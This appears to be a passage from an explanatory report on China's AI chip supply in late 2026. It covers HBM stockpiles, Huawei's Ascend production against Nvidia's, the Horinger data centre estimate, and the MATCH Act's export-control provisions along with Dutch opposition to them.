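BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. According to Patel and colleagues, China obtained 13 million stacks from all suppliers, including 7 million that Samsung shipped between the announcement and the deadline. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips. Huawei thus had a stock of foreign memory as well as foreign dies.

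Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 because the foreign memory would run out. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's similar estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM also relies on SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT. If Epoch AI's total is right, the forecast of a fall was wrong, mainly because Huawei found a use for slower memory.

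A language model answers a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes the answer piece by piece, fetching large amounts of data from memory for each piece. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage and gave it memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT has the same computing dies but uses scarcer HBM that delivers 4 terabytes a second, which suits it to the second stage. Patel and colleagues had dismissed the slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for large-scale use of leading models.

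HBM still appeared to be in short supply in late 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei had raised the price of its 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent in two months. In October, Reuters' sources said that CXMT was about to start producing a more advanced generation, HBM3E, although little more than 20 percent of the chips were usable, according to ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026). Huawei is working on its own HBM design and plans to present it at a chip conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026).

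Patel and colleagues write that in the 2025 trade talks, the Chinese government asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. They estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. If so, the memory controls of December 2024 did more than the fab rule of October 2022 to limit how many AI chips China could make. The fab rule and the EUV ban still affected how much each chip could do.

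### China's AI computing power in late 2026

Epoch AI compares chips in H100-equivalents, which measure peak calculating speed relative to Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. Huawei's 2026 production comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share is at most 6 percent. Somala and Bye (2026) put the gap at roughly 25 times in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is nearly seven times as powerful.

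The smaller dies of the Ascend 950 are part of the reason. Epoch AI counts the 950 as about half an H100 and the older 910C as 0.76 of one, although it has to compare the two using different number formats. Huawei seems to have given up some speed per chip so that SMIC could make more of them.

With 5 million 910Cs, Huawei would have had about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of Nvidia's output. More memory would therefore have helped a great deal without closing the gap with Nvidia. Imports could add to China's supply much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that importing 3 million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

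Peak speed also does not account for software, which Epoch AI considers much less mature at Huawei. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Running a finished model is easier than training one. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), half of them got a first response within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. These responses are fast for such long requests, but most of the input was cached, so the chips did not have to process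 it again. DeepSeek did not say how many chips it used, and its code also supports Nvidia chips.

The 950 is thus good enough for a major commercial service, which fits Ahmad and Wagner's argument that Chinese chips can be strategically important without matching TSMC's best. Supply is a more obvious problem than performance. In September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because demand at home exceeded what it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

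Data centres provide a rough check on how many chips are in use. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (November 2026) studied Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales from about four months before each building opened to work out which chips it could have installed. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (90 percent confidence range 36,000 to 141,000).

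Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This comparison is a better measure of how many chips Huawei can gather in one place than of China's overall capacity, since a company can spread its chips over many sites. The estimate is also based on the older Ascend chips, so much of Horinger's computing power may come from dies made by TSMC. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's first building designed for the Ascend 950 should open in February 2028.

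## From named fabs to whole companies, 2025 and 2026

By early 2025, American suppliers faced a presumption of denial on almost anything they wanted to sell SMIC, whatever the fab made. But the restriction applied only to the companies BIS had named, and equipment shipped from the Netherlands or Japan was exempt. BIS then issued a rule that automatically covered the subsidiaries of listed companies, but suspended it after six weeks. Members of Congress drafted a bill to cover all of SMIC's plants, all immersion scanners and the servicing of machines SMIC already owned, but Congress had not passed it by 6 December 2026.

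### Majority-owned subsidiaries

Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions on a company did not apply to its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS had listed them too. Applied Materials kept supplying unlisted SMIC affiliates after December 2020, and a listed company could set up new unlisted subsidiaries.

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. If SMIC held 30 percent of a new fab and Huawei 25 percent, for example, the rule would apply from the day the fab was founded. An exporter who knew that a buyer had a listed owner had to find out the size of the stake or apply for a licence.

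A fab's ownership is easier to check than what it makes, but companies can easily rearrange it. If SMIC held 49 percent of a fab and an unlisted investment fund held the rest, the rule would not apply, even if SMIC's engineers ran the fab. The rule also would not cover an independent foundry that had learned SMIC's process, as Hua Hong reportedly has.

Ten days after BIS issued the rule, China announced broad export controls on rare earths. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea on 30 October, and each side suspended its new measure for a year from 10 November. BIS set its suspension to end on 9 November 2026, so the rule was due to return the next day unless the agency extended the suspension. A president can trade away a regulation much more easily than a statute, which is one argument for putting such controls into statute.

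### The MATCH Act

The main proposal for such a law is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. Much of it addresses problems that SMIC's 7 nm line exposed.

One problem was that the first Dutch overlay threshold left out ASML's NXT:1980Di, which was good enough to make 7 nm chips. The House bill covers all immersion DUV scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". It also covers other "chokepoint" tools, meaning those that China does not make both in high volume and to the market leader's standard. The US would refuse licences to send any of these tools to China, except to existing fabs owned by companies based outside China and the other countries the bill targets. The Dutch now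 require a licence for the 1980Di, but they can still grant one for a fab that makes older chips.

A second problem was that sellers had to know what a fab made. Under the bill, every plant that SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC own or control would be a "covered facility", whatever it makes. A supplier could no longer sell SMIC a versatile machine on the understanding that it was for 28 nm chips. It would also not help SMIC to carry wafers between two of its own buildings, or Hua Hong to equip a plant for 28 nm and upgrade it later.

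Chinese toolmakers' plants are also covered facilities, so that the companies cannot use American or allied parts to build replacements for the banned machines.

The first draft covered more than its sponsors can have intended. It included companies that had a joint development agreement with any Chinese toolmaker. Fabs commonly work with toolmakers to test new machines, so few Chinese chipmakers could have been sure they were not covered. The draft also included any plant that had ever manufactured "at the direction of" Huawei, and did not require the plant to be in China. Read literally, that could include the TSMC fabs in Taiwan that made Huawei's chips until 2020.

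The third problem was that other countries' companies could supply what American companies could not. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. If a country did not, the US would apply its own rules to any of that country's products that contained a controlled American part or a chip made with American technology, as practically every modern chipmaking machine does.

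The US could also restrict important components. For example, it could forbid Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary, to supply lasers for scanners bound for China, without having to claim authority over the Dutch scanners themselves. This would work better with Japan's help, because the Japanese company Gigaphoton makes similar lasers.

### What changed in April

Two more versions followed within three weeks. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. Another Republican and two Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, co-sponsored it. Baumgartner then offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), dated 20 April, to replace the House text.

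| | House, 2 April | Senate, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match the controls | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences to sell covered tools | denied | denied | presumption of denial |
| Licences to service machines in covered plants | denied | denied | required, with no policy of denial |
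| Huawei and Hua Hong | named | named | not named |
| Expiry | after five years | none | after five years |

The Senate bill puts more emphasis on diplomacy. Before extending American rules to an ally's products, officials would have to certify that talks with that country had failed and that further delay would damage national security. The bill also sets a test for whether China can make a tool for itself, which hardly any advanced tool would pass soon. Chinese suppliers would have to meet 75 percent of demand in the targeted countries, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would have to consider the Chinese tool at least as good a choice as the market leader's.

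The House substitute is weaker, partly because it no longer names Hua Hong. Officials would have to show that a particular Hua Hong plant makes advanced chips before treating it as covered. That brings back the problem of identifying a fab's node, at a company that Reuters reported in March was preparing a 7 nm line. SMIC, CXMT and YMTC remain covered as companies if existing US controls already restrict them.

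The substitute also replaces the mention of immersion scanners with a reference to an entry for scanners on the US control list, leaving out one of that entry's parameters. That parameter is probably overlay, in which case the bill would still cover every immersion scanner.

Two additions help American toolmakers. Officials could not extend the deadline in a way that harmed American companies' technological lead over allied ones, and the act would not direct them to impose controls that allies did not effectively share. BIS would also have to write to the heads of foreign toolmakers when the controls took effect, so that none of them could later claim not to have known.

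In June, Baumgartner proposed adding the act to the House's annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the substitute's deadlines and its softer terms on servicing. It also requires officials to consult allies when choosing which tools and plants to cover, and lets officials keep some reports to Congress confidential. This confidentiality could allow an allied government to tighten its controls without a public announcement.

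### How long would the scanners last?

A ban on new scanners limits how much SMIC can expand. To reduce its existing output, governments would have to make it harder for SMIC to keep its current machines running. The House bill therefore defines servicing broadly, to include calibration, repairs, software updates, training and maintenance advice, whether in person or remote.

The closest test of such a ban is SMIC's experience with its American machines. American toolmakers generally could not support the machines in its advanced Shanghai fabs after October 2022, yet SMIC introduced its N+3 process three years later. When BIS stopped the remaining American supplies to SMIC South in late 2023, a stoppage of several months seemed possible. But Huawei launched a phone with a new SMIC-made processor in April 2024, so production probably did not stop for long.

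This is good evidence that SMIC can manage without authorised American support, but not that it could manage without any outside support, because it had its stockpile, help from Korean suppliers and perhaps diverted American parts. A ban enforced by all the main supplier countries would be a much harder test.

Scanners have not been tested without their manufacturer's support even to the extent that American tools have, because Dutch law has restricted scanner maintenance only indirectly. There is no public record of a fab running modern immersion scanners at 7 nm for years after losing that support.

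Some parts would certainly wear out. The electrodes in a scanner's laser erode as it fires, so the fab has to replace the laser's chamber from time to time. But a scanner that still works may be useless for 7 nm chips because its overlay has drifted. By Burn Lin's targets, scaled to the wire pitch, N+2 tolerates an overlay error of about 2 nm and N+3 only about 1.6 nm. ASML allows a 1980Di an error of up to about 1.6 nm. If that error grew by half a nanometre, the machine would miss both targets, though it could still print most layers of a 28 nm chip. SMIC may have some newer scanners with more margin, but a servicing ban should affect its most advanced chips first.

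How quickly SMIC would lose machines altogether depends on a failure rate that nobody has published. Suppose that, once the spare parts run out, a fixed share of the working scanners fails beyond repair each year. The share still working after t years is

(1 − r)^t

where r is the annual failure rate. At 10 percent a year, 59 percent of the scanners would still work after five years. At 30 percent, about half would work after two years and 17 percent after five. SMIC could slow the decline by taking parts from broken machines, buying used ones or finding Chinese replacements. Stockpiled parts would delay the start of the decline, and allied governments' 150 days would give SMIC time to buy more.

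A ban would also be hard to enforce on individual engineers. ASML would have to obey it, but Chinese engineers who had learned to maintain its machines could go to work for SMIC or a local repair company.

A licence requirement for servicing would be weaker than a ban, but governments could learn from service engineers what a machine was making, and refuse further help if SMIC used it for restricted chips. With a complete ban, they would lose both that information and the threat of withdrawing support. The House substitute allows for licensing but is ambiguous about how strict it should be. Officials would have to certify each year that they and their allies review servicing applications "under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to sales, or merely that the US and its allies use the same test.

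### Equal treatment, sovereignty and retaliation

Experience gives the act's supporters a good argument. American toolmakers lost business at SMIC's advanced fabs to competitors from allied countries, and SMIC kept making chips anyway. Toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research therefore have good reason to prefer controls that apply equally to ASML and Tokyo Electron. The cause also has support in both parties. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who backs the act, summed up its aim as "don't send equipment to make those chips to China" (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

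The Dutch government formally rejected the act in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

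That warning is close to accurate for the first House draft, because so few Chinese chipmakers could have been sure it didn't cover them. The later House versions are less strict. ASML could still supply existing foreign-owned fabs and sell older kinds of scanner to Chinese companies that the act did not cover, but it would lose its largest Chinese customers and its immersion sales to all Chinese-owned fabs. Faisal reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026.

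Members of the Dutch parliament told Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage it was supposed to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The act could leave ASML with less money for research. It could also lead ASML and Tokyo Electron to replace American components, which would gradually weaken Washington's main source of leverage over them. Replacing something as specialised as a scanner's laser would take years, though, so this is more of a long-term risk.

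Chinese retaliation is a more immediate risk. When congressional leaders moved to add the act to the defence bill in July, Beijing called the proposed controls a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 came soon after the Affiliates Rule and did much to get it suspended, so Beijing has good reason to try the same thing again.

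The complaint about supply chains also has some merit. Even if SMIC reached the 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026, those wafers would be only about 13 percent of its output by area. A company-wide ban would also affect the fabs that make the rest, including ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Supporters of a ban can reply that SMIC got shared tools because those fabs were exempt. Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on how much disruption to ordinary chips a government will accept to limit advanced ones.

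A ban on all supplies to SMIC would give Chinese toolmakers much of its business in etching and film-deposition equipment, which they already sell. They have no comparable substitute for ASML's immersion scanners, but whoever built the first adequate Chinese scanner would have a guaranteed market, and SMIC would have a strong reason to help make it work.

### The defence bill in December

The sponsors want to pass the MATCH Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Two bills on AI chips would go in with it. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips.

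Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He first signalled support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill, Faisal reports. In the version then under discussion, allies would have 150 days to match the controls, as in the original bills, but companies such as ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission.

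The Dutch continued to oppose the restrictions. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called them "extremely unwise" in Paris with President Emmanuel Macron on 2 December, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). Two days later he announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). As of 6 December, Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.
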